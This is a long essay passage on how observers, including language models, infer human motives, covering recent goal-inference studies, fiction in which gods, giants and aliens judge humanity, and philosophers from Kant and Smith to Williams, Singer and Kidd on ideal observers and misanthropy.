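The systems described so far began with almost no knowledge of human life beyond what their designers gave them. A language model, by contrast, is trained on an enormous amount of text in which people describe, explain and criticise one another's actions. This text could supply many of the assumptions needed to infer values from behaviour, but those assumptions may be wrong. In 2024, Ryan Liu and colleagues found that leading language models predicted that people would choose more rationally than they do. A system with that fault would tend to treat people's mistakes as evidence of what they want. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so the result may no longer hold.

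Some recent tests involve much simpler agents than people. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model had to infer the goal of an agent stacking blocks. After the agent put down one block, the model rated every possible goal as equally likely, on the grounds that nothing yet distinguished them. Once the agent had put block A on block S and block C on block A, the model picked the one goal that required this stack. Admitting uncertainty is useful in an observer, but an agent stacking blocks has little scope for hidden motives.

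Other programs learn to infer agents' goals from the paths they take. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) compares four of them. The most accurate identified the right goal 14 per cent of the time from the first tenth of the path, 36 per cent from the first half and 56 per cent from the whole path. These figures measure only how well it identified goals, not the reasons for having them.

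*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) studies everyday social situations and shows more clearly what knowledge from text can add. It starts from the observation that we learn more from an action when we know what else the person could have done. For example, two people who take bites from the same burrito are probably close, but they may just be hungry if the food truck had only one burrito left.

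In earlier models of this kind, researchers usually listed the alternatives and their costs themselves. Chen and colleagues had a language model do it. Given a short story, it suggests things the two people could have done instead, such as fetching a knife. It then rates how well each action would satisfy them, how much effort it would take and how much it would expose them to each other. A separate probabilistic model uses these ratings to infer what the people want or how close they are. It calculates the discomfort of an action as

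risk × (1 − *I*)^γ,

where *I* is the intimacy of the relationship, from 0 to 1, and γ determines how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy rises.

Suppose that sharing bites has a risk of 4, that γ is 1, and that a pair is equally likely to be close (*I* = 0.9) or distant (*I* = 0.1). The discomfort is then 0.4 for a close pair and 3.6 for a distant one. Suppose their only alternative is to cut the burrito, which causes no discomfort. If there is a knife on the table and they share bites anyway, the probability that they are close is 94 per cent under noisy rationality. If fetching a knife would take 2 units of effort, the probability is 83 per cent, and if it would take 6, it is only 52 per cent. The observer sees the same behaviour in all three cases, and the probability changes only with the effort needed to get a knife.

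In six experiments with 1,554 participants in total, Chen and colleagues report that their model captured the inferences people made about desires, surroundings and relationships. Because the characters were fictional, neither the readers' inferences nor the model's could be checked against an actual friendship.

Milli and colleagues also used a language model as an observer, asking GPT-4 to judge the emotions and political hostility in people's posts. Its judgements led to broadly the same conclusions as those of the human readers. This suggests that GPT-4 can judge how the posts come across to readers, but the researchers did not ask the people who wrote the posts what they had felt.

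It is easier for a language model to agree with people's judgements of others than to judge others accurately, because it learns from people who misjudge one another. Students who read essays about Castro inferred too much about the writers' views, even though the positions had been assigned, and the public wrongly expected people to be less likely to return a lost wallet if it held more money. A model can learn such misjudgements from its training text, along with people's explanations of their own behaviour, including flattering and mistaken ones.

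A language model shown the woman at the collecting box would judge her partly by what it had learned from text, as well as by her behaviour. It could immediately suggest that she might be trying to impress her colleague, a motive that none of the 18 numbers in the onion game could have represented. But how likely it thought this was would depend partly on how often writers suspect donors of showing off, which may be quite different from how often donors do it.

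## Fiction in which an outsider judges humanity

Storytellers have imagined gods, giants and visitors from other planets judging humanity, all of them much more foreign to people than a language model trained on human writing. An author who puts humanity on trial has to decide whom the judge observes, whether the judge interferes, whether people know about the trial and what would count against them.

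### Job and the missing rewards

*Questions on the Book of Job* (Harvey, 2022) dates the Book of Job to about the sixth or fifth century BC. In the story, God praises a devout man called Job to "the satan", a member of the heavenly court who acts as accuser. The accuser replies, "Is it for nothing that Job is God-fearing?" (United States Conference of Catholic Bishops translation). God has protected Job's household and made him rich, and the accuser predicts that Job will curse God if he loses all this.

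God lets the accuser test Job. In a single day, raiders, fire and a great wind take Job's livestock and kill his servants and all ten of his children. Job tears his clothes and blesses God. The accuser then objects that the test left Job himself unharmed, and that a man will give up everything he has for his life. God allows the accuser to cover Job with sores but not to kill him. Job's wife tells him to curse God and die, and he refuses.

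In the Book of Job, the accuser tests whether Job's devotion is selfish by having its rewards taken away. Batson used the same method in his experiments on helping. The accuser predicts what Job will do once the next reward is gone, so he does better than an egoist who explains each failed prediction by naming another selfish desire. Job doesn't know about the conversation in heaven, and if he had known, he might have held out in the hope of a prize.

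The test doesn't rule out every selfish motive. Job may hope that God will give back what he took, or fear that God will do something worse. The test also measures only what Job says. Earlier in the story, he makes burnt offerings after his children's feasts in case they have cursed God in their thoughts, so he knows that people can curse God silently. In the Talmud, the rabbi Rava argues that Job sinned in this way, in his heart though not with his lips.

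The result also depends on how long the observer listens. In the long poem that follows the prose story of the wager, Job accuses God of destroying human hope. At the end, God says that Job has spoken rightly. Harvey concludes that if we take this literally, Job's accusation is true religion and not blasphemy. Job's friends, however, assume that suffering is a punishment, so they infer that he must have sinned, whether or not he knows it.

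Job is a sample of one, and God picks him because there is nobody like him on earth. That choice makes sense for testing the accuser's suggestion that people are devout only for the sake of rewards, because one exception is enough to refute it. Job's example doesn't show how many other people would have passed the test.

The test is also monstrous. Job's suffering is real, whereas Batson's team only pretended to give Elaine electric shocks. In Posen Library's *Prologue to Job*, God complains that the accuser has incited him to destroy Job "for no good reason", using the same Hebrew word the accuser used when he asked whether Job was devout for nothing. God eventually gives Job 14,000 sheep, twice as many as before, and ten new children. According to a note in USCCB's *Job, Chapter 42*, double was the fine for damage done to another person. As Harvey says, the first ten children are still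 dead. A stranger who met Job now would again see a devout man with every reason to be devout.

### Ten righteous people in Sodom

In Genesis, God judges the whole city of Sodom after hearing an outcry against it, which USCCB's *Genesis, Chapter 18* attributes to the victims of injustice and violence there. Victims complain more than contented neighbours do, so an outcry is a biased sample. God says he must go down and see whether the city is as bad as it sounds. Sefaria's *Sodom and Gomorrah* quotes the medieval commentator Rashi, who took this as a lesson that judges should not decide capital cases without seeing for themselves.

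Abraham is more worried about the rule for judging Sodom. He asks whether God would really destroy the righteous along with the wicked if fifty righteous people lived there. God agrees to spare the whole city for the sake of fifty, and Abraham bargains him down in stages to ten. A large city can reach this fixed number much more easily, since ten people are 1 per cent of a town of 1,000 but only 0.01 per cent of a city of 100,000. Observing Sodom could not show that ten was the right number.

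Two angels then arrive in the city looking like ordinary travellers. Abraham's nephew Lot takes them in, and that night the men of Sodom, "to the last man", surround his house and demand to rape his guests. The angels therefore see how nearly all the city's men behave, and because nobody recognises them, nobody behaves well just to impress them. The angels lead Lot's family to safety, and God destroys the city.

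Lot is a difficult case, because he offers the mob his two daughters in place of his guests. A note in the USCCB's *Genesis, Chapter 19* explains this by the obligation of hospitality. If that is right, the one man who treated the strangers well was following a norm that he put above his daughters' safety.

### Two satires about giants

In Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), the king of Brobdingnag, a country of giants, condemns the English without seeing them, relying on what one Englishman, Gulliver, tells him. Over five audiences of several hours each, Gulliver praises his country's noble lords, holy bishops and wise judges while the king takes notes. In a sixth, the king asks questions, including why men ruin their families to get into Parliament when the position pays nothing. In the text reprinted in Lumen Learning's *Brobdingnag (Chapters 4-6)*, he suspects that so much public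 spirit "might possibly not be always sincere", and asks whether these men hope to recover their money at the public's expense.

This is reasonable, since Fran could have carried the heavy box upstairs just to impress her neighbour, and the king is looking for a motive of that kind. Gulliver's testimony is also more believable because he means to flatter his country but reveals damaging facts anyway.

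The king of Brobdingnag's verdict on the English goes far beyond his evidence. He concludes that "the bulk of your natives" are the most pernicious race of vermin on earth, but he has heard mostly about lords, politicians, lawyers and soldiers, along with a century of political history that includes massacres but leaves out everyday life. Gulliver is the only Englishman he has met, and the king hopes that he may have escaped his country's vices by travelling so much. The king also doesn't compare England with his own kingdom, where Gulliver has seen crowds of sick beggars and the execution of a murderer.

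In the next chapter, Gulliver offers to teach the king how to make gunpowder and cannot understand why the king is horrified. Gulliver's offer and his confusion are better evidence for the king's low opinion of humanity than most of what Gulliver has told him, but they come after the king has given his verdict.

The giants in Voltaire's *Micromégas* (1752) start by observing and get almost everything wrong. Micromégas, who comes from a planet of the star Sirius, is 120,000 feet tall, and his companion from Saturn is about 6,000. In the translation on Project Gutenberg, the Saturnian decides that the Earth is uninhabited because he hasn't seen anyone. He then finds a whale with a microscope and concludes that only whales live on Earth. When he finally sees people, on a ship, he thinks he has caught them mating. Micromégas notices that they seem to be talking, makes an ear trumpet from a fingernail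 paring, and learns their language, French.

Micromégas corrects these mistakes by talking with the humans, but he first makes a new one. He supposes that creatures with so little matter must spend their lives thinking and loving. A philosopher on the ship tells him that 100,000 men in hats are at that moment killing 100,000 men in turbans, or being killed by them, over some piles of mud. None of the soldiers cares about the mud, and the rulers who dispute it have never seen it. Someone who had watched only the battle would probably have thought the soldiers wanted the land.

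Micromégas is so angry that he wants to crush the whole human anthill in three steps. The philosopher replies that he should punish the rulers who order massacres from their offices instead. Micromégas then questions the scholars on board, who agree about the distance to the moon but disagree about the soul. He never passes judgement on humanity. He promises the scholars a book that will explain the point of everything, but its pages are blank.

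### Trials by aliens

In Robert Heinlein's novel *Have Space Suit – Will Travel* (1958), a court of many advanced species tries humanity to protect the court's own security. The court has just condemned another species, which regards all others as animals, and removed that species' planet from our space, probably without its star. The court's specimens of humanity are Kip, who is about to leave school; Peewee, an eleven-year-old genius; a Roman centurion; and a Neanderthal, whom the judges exclude as a member of another species.

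Three people are a very small sample. If one human in ten were dangerous, three people picked at random would still have a 73 per cent chance of including nobody dangerous. The court also needs to know what humans would do together with better weapons, which may depend more on their leaders than on the average person. The specimens know they are on trial, though the court also hears recordings of what Kip and Peewee said earlier.

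Kip tells the judges that if they take away the Sun, humans will make another star and come back to hunt them down. A judge could take this threat as courage or as proof of the charge. Kip's conduct on Pluto, where he nearly froze while switching on a beacon to summon help, may be better evidence. He saved his companions, but he also needed the beacon to get home himself. The court postpones its decision for about 19,200 years after two advocates argue that humans are still children. The advocates assume that humans will improve as they grow up, which the court cannot establish from three specimens.

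In the film *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), the alien visitor Klaatu gathers his own evidence about humanity. He lands in Washington, where a nervous soldier shoots him as he holds out a gift. He escapes from hospital and rents a room under a false name to get to know ordinary people. Most of the other lodgers are friendly, and a boy called Bobby shows him the city. Unlike the lodgers, the soldiers knew that Klaatu came from another planet, so fear may explain some of the difference in how the two groups treated him.

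Klaatu stops most of the world's electricity for half an hour to show what he can do, then delivers his message to a meeting of scientists. His people don't mind how humans run their own planet, but will destroy it if humans take their violence into space. They have built robots, including his companion Gort, that attack any aggressor automatically, and nobody can revoke the robots' power to do this. Gort is the nearest thing in these stories to an AI judge, and it doesn't need to infer anyone's motives because its rule is only about acts.

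The threat would also confound any later study of motives. If humans stay peaceful, they may have come to value peace, or they may be afraid of Gort. The same uncertainty applies to Klaatu's own people, who also live under the robots.

In "Encounter at Farpoint" (1987), the first episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, a nearly all-powerful being called Q charges humanity with savagery. Q's soldiers aim their guns at Captain Picard's officers, ready to fire if he pleads anything but guilty. Picard pleads guilty, but a plea made under this threat is even weaker evidence of his beliefs than a pro-Castro essay is of the beliefs of a student required to write it. He then suggests that Q judge his crew by what they do next.

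The crew discover that Farpoint Station, a base on the planet they are visiting, is a captive creature, and that its mate is attacking the people who enslaved it. Picard frees the captive instead of destroying its mate. His choice is humane, but the crew know that Q is watching and that they must pass, so a ruthless captain who guessed what Q wanted would have done the same. Q's charge is also against humanity in general, and the hand-picked officers of a leading starship are a poor sample of it. God chose an exceptional man too, but Job suited that test because the accuser had claimed that even he was devout only for gain.

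In the final episode, "All Good Things..." (1994), Q reveals that the trial never ended. This time Picard saves humanity by understanding a paradox about time. Q first asked whether humans were cruel and now asks whether they can expand their minds, and a species could easily do well on only one of these questions.

### A sacrifice that nobody will see

The *Babylon 5* episode "Comes the Inquisitor" (1995) tries to test altruism without an audience. The Vorlons, an ancient and secretive species, want to know whether Ambassador Delenn is fit to lead in a coming war. Their inquisitor, Sebastian, repeatedly asks who she is and gives her painful shocks when he dislikes the answer. He suspects her of enjoying the idea that destiny has chosen her. When Captain Sheridan comes to rescue her, Sebastian captures him too, and each offers to die for the other. Sebastian warns Delenn that she will die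 alone and forgotten, but she still agrees to die. He tells them that they have passed because they would die for one person, in the dark, where no one would ever know.

This makes fame a poor explanation, but Sebastian sees everything, and Sheridan, whose good opinion Delenn values, is in the room. Delenn also says that her body is only a shell. Her people believe that souls are reborn, so death may be a smaller loss to her than to someone without that belief. Even so, her offer is hard to explain as selfish. A more serious difficulty is that she and Sheridan are already close. Her willingness to die for him is weak evidence of how she would treat millions of strangers, which matters more in someone who is going to lead a war.

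### Points for good motives

The judges in the television comedy *The Good Place* (2016–2020) know exactly why people act, which no psychologist does. Accountants in the afterlife score everything a person does by how much good or harm it causes and by the motive behind it. Tahani raised $60 billion for charity but goes to the Bad Place because she did it to outshine her sister. Eleanor, who seems to have reached heaven by mistake, holds doors open for her neighbours to improve her score. The score doesn't change, because she only wants to avoid being thrown out, but it rises when she decides to leave for the others' sake.

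People who know about the points can no longer earn them, because they would be acting for the reward. A man called Doug Forcett, who guessed most of the rules by luck, spends his life being painfully kind to everybody to earn points, and he must look like a saint to his neighbours. When the characters later run an experiment to find out whether people can improve, they tell the subjects that they are already in heaven. Unlike Job, whose rewards were taken away to test him, the subjects think they already have theirs. They have no need to earn a place, though they may still want their neighbours to like them.

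Even with perfect information about motives, the scores seem unfair. Nobody has qualified for the Good Place in 521 years. A man who gave his grandmother roses in 1534 gained 145 points, but another who did so in 2009 lost 4, because he had ordered them on a phone made in a sweatshop, and the growers had used toxic pesticides and exploited their workers. Both men presumably wanted to please their grandmothers. The accountants know this, but they still have to decide how far a good motive makes up for unforeseen harm, and more information about the motive would not help them decide.

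### What the author already knows

| Story | People examined | Do they know? | What the judge does | What decides the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | One exceptional man | No | Removes his rewards | Whether he curses God |
| Genesis 18–19 | The men of Sodom | No | Sends visitors in disguise | Whether ten people are righteous |
| *Gulliver's Travels* | None, apart from Gulliver | Gulliver does | Questions him | The king's view of English institutions and history |
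| *Micromégas* | A shipload of scholars | Once he speaks | Questions them | He gives no verdict |
| *Have Space Suit – Will Travel* | Three people | Yes | Holds a hearing | Danger to other species |
| *The Day the Earth Stood Still* | Soldiers and lodgers in Washington | The lodgers don't | Lives among them and cuts off electricity | Violence beyond the Earth |
| *Star Trek: The Next Generation* | One ship's crew | Yes | Threatens them and sets puzzles | Savagery, and later imagination |
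| *Babylon 5* | Two people | Yes | Tortures them | Willingness to die for one person unseen |
| *The Good Place* | Everyone who dies | Usually not | Scores their lives | Good and harm done, and motives |

Stories like these are useful because they make a judge's assumptions explicit. Somebody has to say that ten righteous people are enough, or that a bunch of roses takes 4 points off someone's score, and the reader can then disagree. In ordinary conversation, people who call humanity selfish or kind rarely say what share of people they mean, or what would change their view.

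Fiction can't show what real people's motives are, because the author decides what the characters want. The first verse of the Book of Job calls Job blameless before anyone has tested him, and the writers of *The Good Place* tell us why Tahani raised money for charity. Another writer could have given Tahani the same actions but had her act out of love for the people she helped.

Harvey suspects that an ancient editor changed how readers see Job in much this way, by adding the prose story to the poem. He thinks the editor did this partly to make an irreverent book acceptable to pious readers. Job accuses God in the same words with or without the story, but readers who have just seen him bless God after losing his children are more likely to believe he is still devout.

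## Philosophers on judging humanity from outside

Writers of fiction can decide what a judge of humanity knows and which standards it applies. A real outsider would have to learn what people are like, and we would have to decide whether its standards had any authority over us. It might understand every human motive and still judge us by rules we have no reason to accept, or it might share our rules but misread our motives.

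### Kant's missing species

In the closing pages of *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), Kant wrote that to describe the character of a species, we have to compare it with other species we know. Clark remarks in *Kant's Aliens* that this seems harmless as a point about classification. A zoologist can describe lions by how they differ from tigers. But Kant wanted to say what kind of *rational* being humans are, and he concluded that the problem could not be solved because we have never met any other rational beings.

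We can find out how many players give nothing in the dictator game without comparing humans to another rational species. But without that comparison, we can't tell whether humans are unusually mean, because any beings clever enough to follow the rules might do much the same.

An alien visitor could make the comparison Kant couldn't, because it would know its own species. But with only two species to compare, it could see that they differed without knowing which was unusual, and it would probably assume that we were.

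### Beings who think aloud

Kant also imagined rational beings on another planet who cannot think without speaking their thoughts, awake or asleep, in company or alone. Unless they were as pure as angels, he wrote, it is hard to see how they could live in peace or respect one another. Cohen (2008), in *Kant on Anthropology and Alienology*, calls them "sincere aliens" and uses them to explain why human beings hide so much. A man who would like to talk about religion or the government keeps quiet because his listener might use what he says to harm him. If he admits his faults while his listener hides his own, he may lose the listener's respect.

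Kant saw this caution as a sign of something bad in our species, but also as what allows flawed people to live together. Much of it isn't deception. Dinner guests who pretend to find one another charming fool nobody, because everyone knows the custom. A visitor who thought aloud and didn't know it might report that human beings lie throughout dinner.

Watching people openly makes them harder to read. Kant noted that someone who realises that he has an observer becomes embarrassed or puts on an act. Involuntary signs are ambiguous too, since a person may blush from guilt, from a delicate sense of honour or simply because of the accusation. (Kant was less cautious about liars. He believed that if a man who isn't normally cross-eyed looks at the tip of his nose while telling a story, the story is always a lie.)

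On Cohen's reading, a scientist could take the sincere aliens' behaviour at face value, because they hide nothing from others or from themselves. But Kant's description doesn't guarantee that they know themselves. A being who speaks every thought can still have false thoughts about its own motives. If the woman at the collecting box thought aloud, she might say only "those poor children" and still be giving for the warm glow. Kant had argued in the *Groundwork* that honest self-examination can miss this kind of motive.

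### Judges who know enough

Adam Smith, the Scottish philosopher and economist, described an "impartial spectator", a judge whom people imagine. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* traces how this spectator develops in Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). In Smith's account, we judge other people by imagining ourselves in their situation, and we approve if we would feel as they do. We also notice them judging us, and find that some of them lack the facts or have something to gain. Since we want to deserve praise and not merely receive it, we start to imagine a fairer judge, who sees each of us as "but one of the multitude".

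In 1952, the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that any "ideal observer" would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows every fact except moral ones. According to a summary by EPFL, a Swiss university, the exception keeps the theory from being circular, because Firth could not define what is right by the reactions of someone who already knew what was right.

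| | Smith's impartial spectator | Firth's ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The relevant facts | All nonmoral facts |
| Imagination | Can put himself in another person's place | Can picture everything vividly at once |
| Personal stake | None | None |
| Feelings | Ordinary human sympathy | Dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise normal |
| Origin | Our experience of judging and being judged | A philosopher's definition |

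Motives are nonmoral facts, so Firth's observer knows by definition whether the woman wanted the children treated or wanted the glow. Firth assumes this knowledge without explaining how anyone could infer it from her behaviour. To know what the observer would think of her, we have to work out her motive ourselves and then ask how he would react to it. If Dennett is right that there may be no deeper fact about which of two sets of desires a person has, even an omniscient observer may have nothing more to find out.

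Smith's spectator has to work out motives much as we do. Ben-Moshe points out that Smith describes two kinds of sympathy. In the first, the spectator imagines himself in the woman's place at the collecting box and learns why *he* would give. In the second, he imagines being the woman, but to do that well he must already know how she differs from him.

Neither Smith's impartial spectator nor Firth's ideal observer is really an outsider to humanity. Smith called his spectator a "representative of mankind", and Firth's observer is normal by human standards. An omniscient observer from a species that abandons its eggs would know just as much as Firth's, but might react quite differently to a collection for sick children.

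Ben-Moshe objects that Firth's observer, whom Firth compared to God, is so remote from human feeling that we can't tell how he would react or why we should care. It is easier to explain why Smith's spectator should have authority over us, because we construct him from our own experience and want to deserve his approval.

But a judge built from our own experience may share our blind spots. Smith accepted that standards vary between societies. The same spending that would look mean in a Polish nobleman would look extravagant in a citizen of Amsterdam. Similarly, a spectator who applied the standards of a slave-owning society with perfect fairness might consider only the interests of other slave-owners. Ben-Moshe therefore adds a second stage, in which the spectator represents any person at all and so must count the slaves' interests too. This spectator still considers only people, so someone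 who thinks that animals matter could object that the account needs a further stage.

### Williams's aliens

The British philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that we need a judge above humanity. In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams (2008) argued that there is no cosmic point of view from which human beings either matter or fail to matter, but that they matter to us. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how rational or self-aware each of them is. Critics such as the Australian philosopher Peter Singer call this kind of preference for humans "speciesism" and compare it to racism.

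Williams thought that philosophers who appeal to an ideal observer had never seriously imagined being one. He argued that feeling all the world's suffering at once would be unendurable, and that anyone who acted on it would annihilate the planet. Singer answered that the observer would also feel everyone's happiness, and that only an extreme pessimist would assume the suffering outweighs it. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by arguing that an observer at all like us would be too tormented for the happiness to console him. That may be true, but an observer too tormented to weigh the happiness against the suffering is one we may be unable to consult, and his torment doesn't show that he would condemn the world if he could weigh them.

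Williams then imagined aliens who could actually arrive and judge us. They are benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies, and they plan to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. In the hardest version, they also know our history, and they conclude that our prejudices cannot be reformed and that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Williams claimed only that well-informed and kindly aliens might think this, not that they necessarily would. If they did, people who recognise only impartial principles could not rule out that their own reluctance to be removed was another selfish prejudice. He thought the only remaining question would then be "Which side are you on?"

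Singer replied in 2009, in a passage Grau quotes, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He gave the same answer to the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas* (2023). Cowen said he knew of no utilitarian (someone who judges acts by the total well-being they produce) who would fight for the aliens. Singer replied that Cowen had just met one, provided the aliens were wiser than we are, gave human interests their full weight and had done their calculations correctly. He said he would not know what to do if there were no common measure of human and alien happiness.

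The argument depends almost entirely on these conditions. Anyone who met the aliens would have to infer their benevolence from their behaviour, and aliens who only wanted the planet could make the same speeches and show us the same calculations. Their claim that we are beyond reform is also a prediction about how people would behave under institutions that nobody has tried, which we could not confirm even with a perfect record of our history. We could therefore have good reason to resist them even if we felt no loyalty to our species.

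Williams's appeal to loyalty has a different weakness. He showed that loyalty to one's species is a coherent idea that we already use. But loyalty to one's nation is also coherent, and Williams accepted that lies and violence often accompany loyalties of this kind. Asking a soldier which side he is on doesn't settle whether the war is just. We can also appeal to principles other than loyalty and the greatest total happiness. Someone can believe that it is wrong to kill innocent people, whoever they are, for the sake of a better world. The aliens could believe this too, and it would rule out killing newborn babies, who have none of the prejudices the aliens object to.

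It is also unclear who is on our side. Julian Savulescu imagines discovering that half the population is made of silicon instead of carbon. This probably wouldn't bother us much, and he infers that species membership is not what we care about. Grau replies that Williams meant the everyday idea of a human being, which our silicon neighbours would still fit. That seems right, but an idea flexible enough to include them might in time include friendly aliens who had settled here.

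### Condemning the whole species

Cowen also asked Singer what he would say first to a dolphin if AI made conversation possible. Singer said he might ask what it thought of humans, and expected to hear "nothing very positive", partly because people catch dolphins in tuna nets. Some philosophers have reached a similar verdict about humans.

Kidd, in *Varieties of Philosophical Misanthropy*, defines misanthropy as a systematic condemnation of the moral character of humankind "as it has come to be". A misanthrope in this sense judges humanity but need not hate anyone. Kidd takes two ways of responding to this judgement from Kant: the Enemy wants to harm people, and the Fugitive wants to get away from them. He adds the Activist, who tries to change humankind, and the Quietist, who looks for a way to live with its failings.

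David Cooper argued in *Animals and Misanthropy* (2018) that a misanthropic verdict on humanity is justified by how humans compare with animals and how they treat them. Drawing on Cooper, *Virtuous Misanthropes* (2024) calls humanity a failure because people tend to have many deeply rooted moral and intellectual failings. Factory farming is probably the best evidence for this, because it causes suffering on an enormous scale and most people help to pay for it. In 2023 Peter Singer said there had been relatively little progress in the 48 years since the first edition of *Animal Liberation*.

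The farms show how much harm people cause, but not why. A shopper who buys a chicken may not care how it lived, may not know, or may be buying what the family always eats. Singer blames habit and conformity more than cruelty. He thinks people are conservative about food and worry about standing out from their friends and family.

A misanthrope can answer that ignorance is often a failing too, since many dictators passed up a free chance to learn what the recipient would get. This is a fair charge against people who avoid knowing, but not against someone who has never had a reason to wonder. It is also a different charge from indifference, since some dictators presumably chose not to find out because they cared enough to be troubled by the answer.

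People's failings may also come from the institutions they live in. Kidd, in *From Vices to Corruption to Misanthropy*, argues that social practices and institutions are corrupting because they encourage us to develop vices and act on them. A critic could use this point against him. If cheap meat and cheerful advertising make shoppers callous about chickens, the callousness may be due to these arrangements rather than to human nature. A misanthrope who ignored them would make the same kind of mistake as the readers who inferred writers' attitudes from assigned essays on Castro.

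Kidd's definition avoids this objection because the condemnation applies only to humankind as it has come to be, and *Virtuous Misanthropes* leaves open why people fail. But that condemnation doesn't show how people would behave under other institutions, so it doesn't support Williams's aliens, whose case depends on our being beyond reform.

People created these institutions, but a system can be cruel even if few of the people in it are. Suppose ten thousand shoppers each save a pound because a farm keeps its hens in cages. Each shopper's motive is trivial, but the hens suffer as much as if one person had set out to torment them. A judge who inferred how bad the motives were from the size of the harm would misjudge every shopper.

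Most kindness leaves no record. Historians write about massacres, but not about a father who gets up at three in the morning for a sick child, so anyone who judged humanity from the archives would probably think too badly of it. But much cruelty also goes unrecorded, because it happens at home or behind the walls of a farm, so we can't assume that a fuller record would make humanity look better.

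Even with a complete record of human behaviour, someone would have to decide how many nights spent caring for sick children make up for one massacre, or whether they can offset it at all. A father who sits up with his sick child may also buy the cheapest chicken. A misanthrope can condemn the harm he does to the chicken while a defender of humanity praises his care for the child, and both can be right. They disagree about whether those facts add up to a single moral character, for him or for the species.

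At the end of the *Anthropology*, Kant recounts how an official told Frederick the Great that Prussia's schools were doing better now that they assumed people were naturally good. The king replied that the official did not know well enough the accursed race to which they both belonged. Kant found plenty to support the king's opinion, but he took our condemnation of our own species as further evidence of a moral disposition in us. A species wholly indifferent to animals would not produce philosophers who condemn its treatment of them. How much this criticism counts in humanity's favour depends on how many people agree with it and on what food those people then buy.
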